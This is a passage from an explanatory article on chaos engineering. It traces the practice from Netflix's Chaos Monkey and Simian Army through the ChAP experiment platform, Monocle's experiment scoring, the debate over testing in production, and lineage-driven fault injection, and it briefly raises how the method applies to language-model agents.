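# Chaos engineering: deliberate fault injection, from Netflix's Chaos Monkey to learned systems

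## What is chaos engineering, and how did it begin?

Chaos engineering is a method of testing a computer system by deliberately causing faults in it, often while real customers are using it, and checking whether it still works. An engineer might switch off a server, slow down a network connection, or make one program return errors to another. The engineer has some reason to trust the system if customers notice nothing, and otherwise has found a weakness while colleagues are around to fix it. The method developed at large internet companies, above all at the video-streaming company Netflix, where engineers wrote a program called Chaos Monkey to shut down the company's own servers at random.

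*Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017), by Netflix's chaos team, defines the method as the discipline of experimenting on a distributed system to build confidence that it can withstand "turbulent conditions in production". Production is the live system that serves customers, rather than a test copy. The paper's examples of turbulence include a hardware failure, a surge of requests and a malformed value in a configuration setting.

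### A service made of many machines

Every internet service is a distributed system, meaning that its parts run on different computers and exchange messages over a network. The smallest has two machines, a client that sends requests and a server that answers them. The largest, including Netflix's, have thousands of servers, according to the company's paper *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019).

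Suppose someone opens a streaming app. Separate programs, which engineers call services, run on separate servers and supply the parts of the home screen. One recommends films, another stores where the viewer stopped in an episode, and another handles search. Now suppose a server running the recommendation service crashes while the home screen is loading.

The program that assembles the screen can't detect the crash directly, only that no answer has come. Its programmers therefore gave it a timeout, a limit (say, one second) after which it stops waiting. It then retries, sending the same request again. Because the company runs several identical copies of the recommendation service on different servers (redundancy), the retry will probably reach a healthy copy. If no copy answers, the program uses a fallback, a default response that it can produce without the missing service. In Netflix's *5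 Lessons We've Learned Using AWS* (2010), John Ciancutti described the company's fallback for this case, which was to show popular titles instead of personal picks. The screen is duller, but the viewer can still watch a film. Basiri and colleagues give a similar example, in which the service that stores viewing positions fails and the app can start the video from the beginning.

These protections can also cause problems. Suppose the recommendation service normally receives 1,000 requests a second, but slows down until every answer arrives just after the timeout. If each caller retries up to three times, the service now receives as many as 4,000 requests a second, when it could not keep up with 1,000. Engineers call this a retry storm, and *Principles of Chaos Engineering* (2019), the field's short manifesto, lists it among the weaknesses to look for, along with badly chosen fallbacks. Each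 program is running as written, but the programs interact badly, so an engineer who tests each one alone will probably miss the problem.

Also, code for emergencies seldom runs, so a broken fallback can go unnoticed for months. Basiri and colleagues cite a study in which incorrect handling of non-fatal errors accounted for 92% of catastrophic system failures.

### Faults and failures

Researchers on dependable computing distinguish faults from failures, although everyday speech calls both "failures", and chaos engineering makes little sense without this distinction. A fault is the cause of trouble in a component, such as a crashed server, a delayed reply or a wrong value. A failure is a visible departure of the system from the service it should give. In the example, the crash was a fault, and the fallback kept it from causing a failure, which would have been a blank home screen for the viewer.

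Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) set out the standard vocabulary in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. Between fault and failure they place an error, which is a wrong state inside the system that may or may not spread as far as the user. They also point out that the terms depend on where one draws the system's boundary. When the recommendation service stops answering, its failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it. Failures can continue to cause faults in larger systems this way until some protection breaks the chain or a customer notices.

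Fault injection means deliberately causing a chosen fault to see how the rest of the system responds. What an engineer can learn depends a good deal on how the component fails.

The easiest failure to handle is a component that simply stops, since an operator can discard a dead server and let a healthy one take its place. Avižienis and colleagues call systems that fail only in this way "fail-stop".

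A component may also keep working but respond late. Basiri and colleagues describe a case, based on events at Netflix, in which an overloaded server took longer and longer to respond. A program that depended on it put its outgoing requests in a queue with no size limit, and the queue used more and more memory until the program crashed.

Finally, a component may return a wrong value. Some wrong values are easy to catch because their form is wrong too. A garbled message, for example, fails a format check and the receiver discards it. Other wrong values look normal. If the viewer stopped at minute 47 and the service reports minute 12, the app will start the film at minute 12. No timeout expires, so the app doesn't retry or use a fallback. This is a silent failure, one that produces no error message or other immediate signal. Avižienis and colleagues call the undetected error behind it a latent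 error.

### Fault injection before Netflix

Basiri and colleagues concede that the ideas behind chaos engineering "are not fundamentally new". Researchers on fault-tolerant computing had formed a joint committee on terminology by 1980, and by 1988 they were injecting faults into large systems, in an experiment cited in *ProFIPy* (2020), a paper on a later injection tool. By 1997 there were enough methods for Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer to publish a survey of them. Some were very different from anything a web company would try. *Dependability in Embedded Systems* (2024), a survey of fault tolerance in computers built into other machines, ranks physical injection with particle accelerators as the most widely accepted technique.

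Chaos engineering differs from earlier research on software faults mostly in where and when people run the experiments. In *Chaos Engineering*, a review of 96 academic and industry sources, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2024) note that the earlier research concentrated on simulators and test beds, before a system went into use. Chaos engineers prefer to experiment on the live system, or something very close to it, and they repeat the experiments as the system changes. The reviewers present this as a complement to ordinary testing, which is still the way to find out whether a program gives the right output for a known input.

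Internet companies came to the idea through disaster drills. In the early 2000s Jesse Robbins, a trained firefighter, created GameDay at Amazon, a programme of exercises in which engineers deliberately caused major faults, up to cutting the power to a whole data centre, and staff had to respond. Robbins left Amazon in 2006. Google began running its own disaster tests that year, according to Everything Sysadmin's *DevOps* (2012), a blog post by the moderator of a discussion between Robbins and his counterparts at Google and the online marketplace Etsy.

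GameDays take months to prepare, and a company might hold one once a quarter. In *The Antifragile Organization* (2013), Ariel Tseitlin of Netflix compared them to fire drills and explained that Netflix wanted faults every week or even every day, so routine that a real one would not stand out.

### Chaos Monkey

Chaos engineering grew out of Netflix's move from its own data centres to rented servers. In August 2008 a corrupted database stopped Netflix from shipping DVDs for three days, according to a company statement quoted in Constellation Research's *The Big Cloud Lessons from Netflix's Move to Amazon Web Services* (2016). Netflix concluded that it relied too much on single points of failure, large central components whose loss stopped everything. It decided to move to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents out computing power, where it could spread its work over many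 smaller servers. Each server, called an instance, was a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that shares physical hardware with others.

The move did not bring the reliability that Netflix expected. Casey Rosenthal, who later led the company's chaos team, writes in *What Chaos Engineering Is and Isn't* that instances disappeared so often that Netflix had in a way multiplied its single points of failure. Old design habits made this worse. Ciancutti explained that Netflix rarely lost a machine in its own data centres, so it had been reasonable to keep a customer's session details in one server's memory. Netflix lost rented servers more often, along with any data in their memory.

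Chaos Monkey was the answer to this problem. Tseitlin describes a program that read a registry of all running services. Once an hour, it made a random draw for each service and, depending on the result, terminated instances that were serving live customers. The team behind a service could change the probability of termination or opt out. Teams could also ask for an email after each termination, but most did not, since losing an instance no longer did any noticeable harm.

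Netflix engineers first ran each new tool, or "monkey", in a test environment and fixed whatever it broke, until they could see no effect on users' experience. Then they ran it in production for a few months on services that had volunteered, and finally on every service that had not opted out.

Terminating an instance during the working day could harm the most people and embarrass the company, but engineers are there to watch what happens and step in if something goes wrong. They can then build an automatic recovery, so that nobody has to get up when an instance crashes at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. Servers crash at all hours, and with a forty-hour working week, a crash at a random moment has about a three in four chance of coming when the office is closed. Netflix's *The Netflix Simian Army* (2011), a post by Yury Izrailevsky and Tseitlin, explains the practice with the example of a flat tyre.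 A driver with a spare in the boot may not know whether it has air in it, or remember how to fit it. The driver could find out by puncturing a tyre in the driveway every Sunday afternoon and practising the change, which would be expensive with a car but costs almost nothing with a rented server.

The schedule also changed what engineers built, because they could hardly put off preparing for a crash that would probably come within the week. Basiri and colleagues report that all engineers at Netflix came to design routinely for the loss of an instance, though this is the company's account of its own success. The question-and-answer company Stack Exchange had a similar experience by accident, which its co-founder Jeff Atwood describes in Coding Horror's *Working with the Chaos Monkey* (2011). For months, one or another of its servers in Oregon dropped off the network every few days, and nobody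 could find the cause. Meanwhile, Atwood's team added a second server for each essential job that had relied on one, wrote missing fallbacks, and removed every dependency they could do without. Atwood hated the fault but credited it with making the system far more resilient.

Atwood also noted that AWS had just had an outage lasting several days and that Netflix was not on the list of affected sites. This is at most weak evidence that Chaos Monkey helped, because Netflix had designed its services to survive on their own from the start of its move to AWS (Ciancutti called this the "Rambo Architecture"). Nobody can tell from one outage how much the tool contributed.

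Chaos Monkey was in use by 2010, although reference works commonly date it to 2011, the year of the flat-tyre post. On 20 September 2010, two Netflix employees, Greg Orzell and Yury Izrailevsky, applied for a US patent, which they eventually received as *Techniques for assessing the resiliency of a distribution computing service* (Orzell and Izrailevsky, 2018). The abstract of the European version, *Validating the Resiliency of Networked Applications* (European Patent Office, 2021), describes a program that watches the running servers and "at unspecified intervals, picks one and terminates it". The application does not prove that the program was already in use, but Ciancutti's post of 16 December 2010 does, since it lists Chaos Monkey among the first systems that Netflix's engineers built on AWS.

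Chaos Monkey most likely dates from 2010, or just possibly the last weeks of 2009. Ciancutti wrote in December 2010 that Netflix was about one year into its transition to AWS, so a tool built there can hardly be older than late 2009. Owotogbe and colleagues, in their 2024 review, and Rosenthal both date the start of chaos engineering to 2008, but that was the year Netflix had its database accident and decided to move.

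### The Simian Army and the written Principles

By July 2011 Netflix had plans for a family of such programs, called the Simian Army. Several did not inject faults. Janitor Monkey removed unused resources, Security Monkey looked for unsafe settings and expiring certificates, Conformity Monkey shut down instances that broke the company's rules of good practice, and Doctor Monkey took unhealthy instances out of service. Izrailevsky and Tseitlin admitted that much of the army "remains an aspiration". The members that injected faults, including one that came later, differed mainly in how much of the system they disabled.

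| Tool | Fault | Question for the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Chaos Monkey | Loss of single instances | Do other copies take over the work? |
| Latency Monkey | Artificial delays in messages between services | Do callers cope with a service that is slow but still running? |
| Chaos Gorilla | Loss of an availability zone, Amazon's term for a data centre or group of data centres | Does traffic move to the remaining zones? |
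| Chaos Kong | Simulated loss of a whole geographical region | Can another region serve the customers? |

Once Chaos Monkey had made the loss of an instance harmless, Tseitlin writes, Netflix faced the harder problem of instances that still worked but returned more errors than usual or replied more slowly. These are more difficult to detect and survive than dead instances, and Netflix built Latency Monkey to simulate them. By making the delays very long, engineers could also imitate the complete loss of a service for one caller while the service kept working for everyone else.

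The larger exercises came more slowly. In 2013 engineers still ran Chaos Gorilla by hand, because the control system that would rebalance the load was unfinished. On 24 December 2012, the AWS components that route requests to servers had suffered a rolling outage, and Netflix's customers could not choose and start a film. Practice at losing single servers had not prepared Netflix for this, and the outage made the need for Chaos Kong clear. Amazon would not let Netflix take down a region that other customers were using, so for Chaos Kong the engineers acted as if a region had failed, redirected its traffic to other regions and watched the effects. By the time Basiri and colleagues wrote their paper, Netflix was doing this once a month.

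Netflix promised in April 2012 to publish Chaos Monkey's code. It announced the release on 30 July, the date given in the bibliography of *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (2017). SiliconANGLE's *As Promised, NetFlix Open Sources Chaos Monkey* (2012) reported the release two days later, along with Netflix's claim that the tool was flexible enough to work with other cloud providers.

The field still had no agreed definition. Rosenthal recalls catchphrases about "pulling out wires" and "breaking things", and little clarity about what the activity was for. Netflix asked Rosenthal to form a chaos engineering team in early 2015, and after about a month of work the team produced the *Principles of Chaos Engineering*. The document turned a habit of breaking servers into a procedure for controlled experiments. Its original definition referred to experiments on "a distributed system",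 but the March 2019 version refers only to "a system", so it can also cover other kinds of systems.

By then the practice had spread beyond Netflix. Basiri and colleagues wrote that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Facebook used similar techniques, and the 2024 review adds LinkedIn, Slack, and firms in finance and health care.

### From servers to learned components

Most of this experience concerns parts that stop or slow down. In *Chaos Engineering in the Wild*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2025) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that use any of ten chaos engineering tools, and classified 2,410 injected faults in 1,275 repositories. Network faults made up 44.85% and terminated instances 29.96%. Most of the rest strained resources such as memory or processors. Faults inside the application, such as an unhandled exception or a slow function, made up 2.57%. Public code cannot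 show what companies do in private, but the small share of application faults suggests that practitioners have less experience with them.

Many systems now include learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Recommendation services are a familiar example. Chaos engineers have usually treated these components as either responding or not responding. The old Netflix fallback, for instance, shows a list of popular titles when the recommender does not respond, but not when it responds promptly with bad recommendations.

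A language model is a learned component that produces text. Given some text, it computes a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. The surrounding software usually picks one at random, in proportion to these probabilities, then repeats the process for the next piece. This is called sampling, and it means the same question can get different answers. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives a task, takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action, until it finishes or something stops it. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that the model writes and ordinary software carries out, for example to search the web, change a file or send an email.

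Such a system runs on servers and depends on networks, so it can suffer every fault that Chaos Monkey and similar tools inject. It can also fail in a way that none of them imitates. Suppose a customer asks an agent for a flight on the 12th and the agent books one on the 21st. Every server is healthy, every tool call succeeds, and the airline returns a valid confirmation number. This is a behavioural failure, in which the component appears to work normally but does the wrong thing. Chaos engineers developed their method on servers that they could replace with identical copies, and on faults that mostly caused missing or late responses. How much of that method still works when the component has learned its behaviour, varies from one run to the next, and fails by doing the wrong thing instead of stopping?

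## How is a chaos experiment designed and run?

A chaos experiment resembles a drug trial. Engineers choose two comparable groups of users, cause a fault for one group only, and check whether that group can still use the service as well as the other. *Principles of Chaos Engineering* sets out four steps:

1. Define the steady state, a measurable output that shows the system is working normally.
2. Form the hypothesis that the steady state will continue in both the control group, which gets no fault, and the experimental group, which does.
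3. Cause a fault that happens in real life, such as a server crash or a broken network connection.
4. Look for a difference in steady state between the two groups, which would count against the hypothesis.

Engineers need the control group because traffic also changes for reasons unrelated to the injected fault. If a big football match draws viewers away from a streaming service, viewing drops in both groups, so engineers don't attribute the drop to the fault.

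The hypothesis is always that users will notice little or nothing. AWS's *REL12-BP04 Test resiliency using chaos engineering*, a page of guidance for Amazon's cloud customers, advises against running an experiment when engineers already know that the system will fail, because they would learn nothing new. It also recommends naming the fault, the protection that should deal with it, and the expected result in numbers. In one of its examples, 20% of the machines in a group go down. The hypothesis contains three predictions, any of which could prove wrong: the system will still answer 99% of requests to create a transaction within 100 milliseconds, replacements will be handling traffic within eight minutes, and staff will receive an alert within three.

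### What to measure

The Principles also list five "advanced principles" for an ideal experiment. One is to build the hypothesis around the steady state of the whole system, which engineers measure by the system's output rather than inside its parts.

Netflix's main measure is stream starts per second (SPS), the number of viewers who successfully begin a video each second. Basiri and colleagues chose it because they ultimately care about whether people can find and watch videos. SPS rises and falls smoothly over the day, in much the same pattern as the week before, so an unexpected change suggests trouble. Basiri and colleagues suggest that an online shop might count completed purchases.

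Engineers could also measure processor load or the time a database takes to answer, but these internal measurements may not show whether users are affected. In *A Sticky Situation*, a 2021 talk about Netflix's experiments, Tucker describes an engineer who sees processor use rise by 3% and can't tell whether a change is safe to release. A struggling service may have fallbacks good enough that no viewer notices. A service can also look healthy while its users have problems. Tucker once moved part of the playback software to a new service that returned the list of audio languages in a different order, which broke devices that had come to rely on the old order.

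Engineers also cannot check each part against a specification, because nobody has a complete one for a system this large. Basiri and colleagues therefore prefer to ask whether users are complaining. Their hypothesis is about the system's output, though they still watch internal measurements during an experiment and may stop it early because of them.

This choice has a cost, because a film that starts at the wrong minute still counts as a success.

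### The other four principles

*Vary real-world events.* Programmers who test their own code tend to test the "happy path", where nothing goes wrong. Chaos engineers choose events that really occur, and give priority to those that are frequent or would do the most damage. Past outages are an obvious source. The events can also include things that aren't failures, such as a surge in traffic.

One principle of chaos engineering is to run experiments in production, because systems behave differently under different traffic and synthetic traffic doesn't reliably take the same routes as real requests. Practitioners disagree about this principle more than any other.

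*Automate experiments to run continuously.* Results go out of date. Netflix engineers change code and settings hundreds of times a day, so a service that survived a fault last month may not survive it now, and repeating every experiment by hand would take too much work. In *Fault Injection in Production*, John Allspaw (2012), who ran such exercises at Etsy, warns that if a system handles automatic faults so well that nobody notices them, staff can develop the complacency that the exercises are meant to prevent. Allspaw recommends continuing to tell people when, where and how the faults occur.

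*Minimise blast radius.* The blast radius is the number of users, requests or outside parties that an experiment can harm. An experiment in production usually exposes a weakness by causing trouble for some customers, so the engineer has a duty to keep that trouble small and short. Basiri and colleagues did not list this among their original four principles, though they described limiting a fault to some users. Netflix's engineers had reason to add it, because some of their experiments had spread to more users than intended and they had to make emergency stops, as they admit in *Minimize Blast Radius*, a chapter of their 2017 O'Reilly book. The chapter opens with the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which began with a test of backup power for the reactor's coolant pumps.

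### Failing the bookmarks service

Netflix could inject faults into live traffic before it could reliably interpret the results. Hochstein (2018), in *What I have learned doing chaos at Netflix*, explains that engineers couldn't tell whether a weakness existed if they injected too few faults, but risked hurting customers if they injected more. To address this, a team of one to four engineers spent about three years building the Chaos Automation Platform (ChAP), which exposes a small number of users to a fault and compares them with an equally small control group.

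*Automating chaos experiments in production* gives the example of an experiment on bookmarks, the service that stores where each viewer stopped watching. Another service, named API, calls bookmarks to get this position. The hypothesis is that people can still watch videos when all of these calls fail.

An engineer uses a web page to specify the fault and the service to observe, in this case API, which runs on 180 servers. ChAP leaves those servers unchanged and arranges for two small copies of the cluster, each 1% of the original size, rounded up to two servers. One copy, which Netflix calls the baseline, will serve the control group, and the other, called the canary, will serve the experimental group.

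The control group gets a new cluster, even though 180 working servers are available for comparison, because a server that has just started can behave differently from one that has run for weeks. Kaul and Phillips explain in *Introducing Kayenta* that two new clusters share these start-up effects, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the change under test.

At first the new clusters receive no requests, because no other service knows their addresses. ChAP then sends instructions to Netflix's gateway, a program that all requests from viewers' devices pass through. The gateway picks 1% of active users at random for the control group and another 1% for the experimental group. It labels every request from these users.

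Suppose a viewer in the experimental group reopens a film she left at minute 47. The label on her request carries two instructions: send any call for API to the experimental cluster, and fail any call to bookmarks. Each service that handles the request passes the label on. When a server in the experimental cluster is about to call bookmarks, shared code reads the label and produces an error instead of making the call. The bookmarks service is still healthy, and everyone outside the experimental group can use it as usual. If the fallback works, the film starts from the beginning, which still counts as a successful start. A viewer in the control group has a label with only a routing instruction, and her film resumes where she left off.

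The shared code can produce only errors and delays, but these can imitate many other failures. A faulty release often looks to callers like a service returning errors, and a server short of memory often looks like a slow one.

Each viewer stays in the same group throughout the experiment, which in 2021 usually lasted 45 minutes to an hour. Tucker contrasts this with how Netflix usually tested new code, by sending individual requests to a few servers running it. If one of those servers failed, the app's retry would probably reach an ordinary server and succeed, which protected the viewer but hid the problem. In a ChAP experiment, every retry is given the same fault. This makes the effect easier to see, but retrying no longer protects the viewer, so ChAP has to be able to stop the experiment quickly.

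Netflix's main measurement system was too slow for this, because its latest reliable data were typically five minutes old. ChAP therefore starts a separate program that counts successful and failed video starts and downloads in each group and reports the counts every second. If the experimental group does much worse, ChAP signals the gateway to stop rerouting requests and injecting faults, then removes the two clusters. Tucker shows one experiment that ChAP stopped after about two and a half minutes and another that lasted about one minute.

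### Comparing the two groups

This automatic stop relies on a fairly crude test. At the end, the program Kayenta makes a more careful comparison, covering video starts as well as internal measurements such as response time and processor use. Kayenta is part of the release system Spinnaker, whose documentation, *How canary judgment works*, describes the default method. For each measurement, Kayenta applies the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the readings from both groups together and checks whether one group's tend to rank higher. The test does not require the readings to follow a bell curve.

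Kayenta also estimates how large the difference is. The usual estimate for this test, the Hodges-Lehmann estimate, is the median of all the differences found by subtracting each control reading from each experimental reading. Kayenta puts a 98% confidence interval around it and flags a difference only if the whole interval is further from zero than a quarter of the estimate. Suppose the estimate is that responses take 40 milliseconds longer in the experimental group. The threshold is then 10 milliseconds, so Kayenta can flag the slowdown if the interval runs from 15 to 65 milliseconds, but not if it runs from 5 to 75.

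Engineers can also set how large a difference must be to matter. In one example from the documentation, they allow response times to rise by 20%, but a 23% rise still passes because the readings vary too much. A pass therefore means that Kayenta found no clear difference, and a harmful one may still exist.

When an experiment finds a weakness, the cause is often how components interact. In one case, ChAP delayed a call by about 900 milliseconds. The calling program had a limited number of threads (workers that each handle one task at a time), and its timeout was so long that all of them ended up waiting. The program then rejected new work and used the fallback for every request for a while. The engineers fixed this by shortening the timeout.

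### Safeguards

ChAP enforces four general limits:

- Experiments, like Chaos Monkey, run only in working hours (weekdays from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m.).
- All the experiments running at one time can affect at most 5% of the traffic in any of Netflix's three regions.
- An experiment stops automatically if it harms customers too much.
- No experiment runs during a regional failover, when engineers move traffic away from a region in trouble. ChAP makes assumptions about how many requests each region receives, and a failover can make them wrong.

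Ali Basiri said in an interview for QCon San Francisco (2017) that the team also tried faults on a few of its own devices first, as a precaution. The devices were connected to the live system, but only they received the fault. If everything worked, the engineers went on to a larger experiment.

### What the builders found hard

Error counts were too noisy to be a reliable sign of harm. Errors are rare at Netflix, so one device that keeps retrying after failures can noticeably raise the count for its whole group. If that device is randomly assigned to the experimental group, the injected fault looks harmful when it isn't. The team had to substantially raise the error threshold at which experiments stop automatically. Retries also inflate the count. In one of Tucker's experiments, each lost video start appeared as four errors because the app had tried four times.

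Counts of successful starts are steadier, but they can hide a complete failure for a small group of viewers. Suppose one viewer in 500 owns a particular brand of television, and a fault stops all of those televisions from playing. Total starts fall by about 0.2%, which is easy to miss. The team could have put a larger share of small groups like this into its experiments, but was reluctant to expose more of those viewers to harm.

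ChAP also could not imitate every fault. In one experiment it made calls to a service return errors, and the rest of Netflix coped well. But Netflix also had an incident in which none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them. The experiment had not covered this case because ChAP could inject only one type of error at each point. The earlier paper *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* reports that the tool also could not affect the calls a service makes while starting up. The injection code sat in shared Java libraries, so the team would have needed new versions for other languages. Even an update to the existing libraries could take months to reach every service.

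Few teams used ChAP, according to Hochstein's slides, even though its builders simplified the web page and worked directly with teams that seemed good candidates. The builders then wrote Monocle, a program that generates experiments automatically. Service teams would soon ignore a tool that raised false alarms, so someone on the chaos team had to check each apparent weakness by hand, which was slow and tedious.

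The method was a poor fit for services with little traffic, which produce too few readings for a reliable comparison. Tucker also advised against experiments on services that don't affect the measurements ChAP monitors, since an experiment could do harm without anyone noticing. In 2021 Netflix did not run these experiments on its sign-up process, because its monitoring there wasn't good enough.

### The argument over testing in production

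Rosenthal, Hochstein and colleagues (2017) write in *Run Experiments in Production* that "We'll test it in prod" is a common joke among programmers, meaning that nobody will test the code properly. The traditional advice is to find a bug as early as possible, long before any customer encounters it.

Basiri and colleagues argue that some weaknesses can't be found in a test copy of the system. They could not build a full copy of Netflix, and even a company that could copy its whole system would get some details wrong, because simulated users, for example, don't behave quite like real ones. Allspaw adds that nothing bad happens if a test copy fails to recover, so engineers can build mistaken assumptions into their recovery plans without noticing. Like Netflix, he prefers faults to happen while a team is watching.

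*The Data Canary* (Amados, 2026) describes an incident at Netflix in which a manual repair accidentally emptied a data feed for some titles, and playback failed. Netflix's checks on new code missed this because no code had changed. The company now uses its chaos platform to test each new version of the catalogue data on a small share of viewers. The engineers had considered replaying copies of real requests instead, but a replay would reach only the catalogue service, while the harm might appear later, when a device tried to play something.

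To test the new system, they corrupted data, for example by blocking popular titles, and sent about 0.2% of global traffic through it. The system detected the problem in two and a half to four minutes and blocked the bad data from general release. This kind of experiment can therefore catch bad data as well as crashes, provided the bad data stops people watching, but it would probably have missed the wrong artwork on a film that still played.

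Allspaw's own example is less clear-cut. In 2012 Etsy cut its new payment system off from an outside fraud-detection service. Payments were supposed to go ahead without the check, and they did, but only after 60 seconds, because nobody had set a timeout and the default applied. The team found an oversight that was easy to fix, but the same exercise on a test copy would probably have found it without making real customers wait longer to pay.

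Many practitioners are more cautious than the Principles. Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues (2025), in *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!*, reviewed 50 blog posts and similar sources, mostly from companies that sell tools. They linked 42 to defining a steady state and 35 to containing the impact, but only 16 to running experiments in production. Not mentioning production doesn't imply rejecting it, but several of the writers did advise against experimenting there because of the risk. Honeycomb, which has tested its own service against the loss of a whole availability zone, believes that most companies experiment outside production. Owotogbe and colleagues' definition of chaos engineering covers "production-like or actual production environments".

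AWS recommends trying each fault outside production first, then moving to production with a control group where feasible. If experimenting on real customers' traffic is too risky, engineers can send artificial requests to the production servers. Equal Experts' *Where to run a chaos day* cites Nora Jones, one of ChAP's builders, who wrote that Netflix learned a lot just from automating its experiments, before running any of them in production.

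How much risk is acceptable depends largely on whether the harm is reversible. A Netflix viewer whose film won't start can try again later. In a payment system, however, stopping the experiment does not stop the transactions already under way, as InfoQ's *Implementing Chaos Engineering in Financial Payment Systems* explains. At one company, a nightly job settled about 50,000 transactions in 75 seconds. When an experiment simulated the loss of its server after 58 seconds, 14,000 transactions were marked as started in the company's database but missing from the clearing house's records, and staff needed six hours to sort them out by hand. The share of servers in an experiment is a poor measure of its blast radius in payment systems, since one server may handle thousands of payments. Most banking rules also require formal approval before anyone deliberately disrupts a live system.

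The article therefore recommends starting with a close copy of the system and simulated traffic, though it notes that real traffic is less regular and may expose problems that the copy did not. Engineers then move to production, beginning with services that don't handle payments, such as dashboards. They test backup payment services next, between 3 and 5 a.m. on weekdays. Netflix avoids those hours because its engineers are asleep, but a payment company has the fewest transactions at risk then. The main payment services come last, and most teams need six to twelve months to get that far.

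## How do engineers decide which faults to inject?

Engineers can't test every combination of faults because there are too many. If a request depends on 100 services, each of which can be up or down, there are 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. Testing them all at one per second would take almost three trillion times the age of the universe. If each service can also be slow, there are 3^100 combinations, or about 5 × 10^47, and this still leaves out wrong values and the order in which faults occur.

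Limiting the number of simultaneous faults reduces the number of combinations to test, but that number grows quickly as the limit rises. In *Monkeys in Lab Coats*, a talk from March 2016, Alvaro and Andrus calculated the combinations for 100 services. There are 100 ways to fail one service, nearly 4 million ways to fail four at once, and 16 billion ways to fail seven.

### Random choice and expert judgement

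Chaos Monkey picks its targets at random. Engineers can use this method without knowing how a service works, and it suits a tool that injects only one kind of fault into similar servers. But random selection is poor at finding weaknesses that appear only when several faults occur together. Suppose a request fails only when four particular services out of 100 are down. An engineer who tried a random set of four every hour, day and night, would need about 450 years on average to find that combination. Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016), in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, add that random search wastes experiments on faults that could not affect the user.

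Netflix also relied on experts. Kolton Andrus, then an engineer there, met the team behind each service, discussed what could go wrong and wrote the tests by hand, according to InfoQ's *Monkeys in Labs Coats*. Alvaro and Tymon's *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing* describes how such experts work. They watch the system when it is healthy, build a mental model of its backups, and choose faults that should defeat all the backups at once. This finds real bugs, but the experts are rare and expensive, and they must repeat the work for every new combination of services.

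### Ranking by importance

Monocle, the Netflix program that generates experiments for ChAP, replaces some of this judgement with arithmetic. It gives each dependency of a service a criticality score, then uses that to score each possible experiment:

criticality = type × traffic × (1 + retries) × connections

experiment score = criticality × safety × experiment weight

A dependency here is either a client, the code that calls another service, or a wrapper, code around such a call that can add a timeout and a fallback. *Automating chaos experiments in production* gives these values:

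| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Type | 100 for a wrapper, 1 for a client |
| Traffic (share of incoming requests that use the dependency) | 0 below 0.1%, 10 below 1%, 100 below 10%, otherwise 1,000 |
| Retries | The number of retries in the settings |
| Connections | The number of clients inside a wrapper, or of wrappers around a client |
| Safety | +1 if the experiment seems safe, −1 if not |
| Experiment weight | 3 for an error, 2 for a delay just short of the timeout, 1 for a delay just beyond it |

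Suppose a wrapper around the call to bookmarks handles 40% of incoming requests, allows one retry and contains one client. Its criticality is 100 × 1,000 × 2 × 1 = 200,000. If the experiments seem safe, the one that makes the call return an error scores 600,000, the one with the shorter delay 400,000 and the one with the longer delay 200,000. A similar wrapper that handles 0.5% of requests and allows no retries has a criticality of 1,000, so its error experiment scores only 3,000 and runs later.

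Wrappers score so highly because the team wanted to check fallbacks first. Monocle marks an experiment as unsafe if, for example, a fallback is missing or a user has recorded that the dependency's failure affects video starts. It runs only experiments with positive scores, in order, and skips any that ran recently or that failed and still need an engineer's attention.

The experiments revealed several badly set timeouts and some services that mattered more to the business than their owners had intended. Just collecting the settings in one place also exposed problems. For example, Monocle could warn that a wrapper timed out after 1,000 milliseconds even though the call inside it could take 4,000.

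The weights are rules of thumb, which Hochstein listed as a limit of the automated experiments. They give a score of zero to any dependency used by fewer than one request in 1,000, so Monocle never tests it, even though a broken fallback can stay hidden longest in rarely used code. Monocle also tests dependencies one at a time, so it can miss a weakness that appears only when two fail together.

### Working backwards from success

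Peter Alvaro, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and two colleagues developed lineage-driven fault injection (LDFI) to find the combinations of faults worth testing. A system survives faults because it has more than one way to produce a good result. So LDFI starts from a request that succeeded, records everything that supported the success (its lineage), and looks for the smallest sets of faults that would remove every support.

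Suppose a viewer's app asks for her place in a film. The request goes through the API service, which can get the answer from either the bookmarks service or a cache, a store of recent answers. There are two routes to success:

- API and bookmarks
- API and cache

To block the route through bookmarks, an engineer must fail the API or bookmarks. To block the route through the cache, the engineer must fail the API or the cache. Both routes have to be blocked, which gives the formula

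(API or bookmarks) and (API or cache)

where each name means that the service fails. The smallest solutions are the API alone, or bookmarks and the cache together. Failing only bookmarks is pointless because the cache still works, and failing the API and the cache adds nothing to failing the API. With three services anyone can see this, but for larger systems LDFI passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program that searches efficiently for ways to make such a formula true.

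In practice, LDFI may start without a record of the cache, because a request that bookmarks answered never used it. Based on that request alone, a bookmarks failure might cause an error, so LDFI makes bookmarks fail. The request still succeeds, and its record now shows the cache. LDFI adds the new route to the formula and next makes bookmarks and the cache fail together. Either the viewer sees an error, which is a bug, or the request uses another fallback, such as starting the film from the beginning, which LDFI also adds to the formula. Every experiment therefore finds a bug or reduces the number left to try.

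Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein (2015) tested the idea in *Lineage-driven Fault Injection*, using a prototype called Molly on 14 fault-tolerant systems, many of them standard methods for keeping several computers in agreement. Molly found critical bugs in seven. For the other seven, it guaranteed that no such bug existed within set limits on the kinds of faults and the length of the run. It often needed about a tenth as many runs as random injection.

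### The trial at Netflix

Molly worked only on programs written in a research language, and Netflix had far too many programs to rewrite. Alvaro and Andrus instead used traces, Netflix's existing records of which services had handled each request. Traces are much less detailed than Molly's records, but over time they are enough to reveal fallbacks.

The team also had to define success. Netflix's servers sometimes returned the standard success code even when the customer could see an error, so the researchers relied on reports from viewers' devices instead. They injected each set of faults into several requests and recorded a bug only if more than 75% failed. They also counted it as a failure if no reports arrived, because some faults had disabled the reporting.

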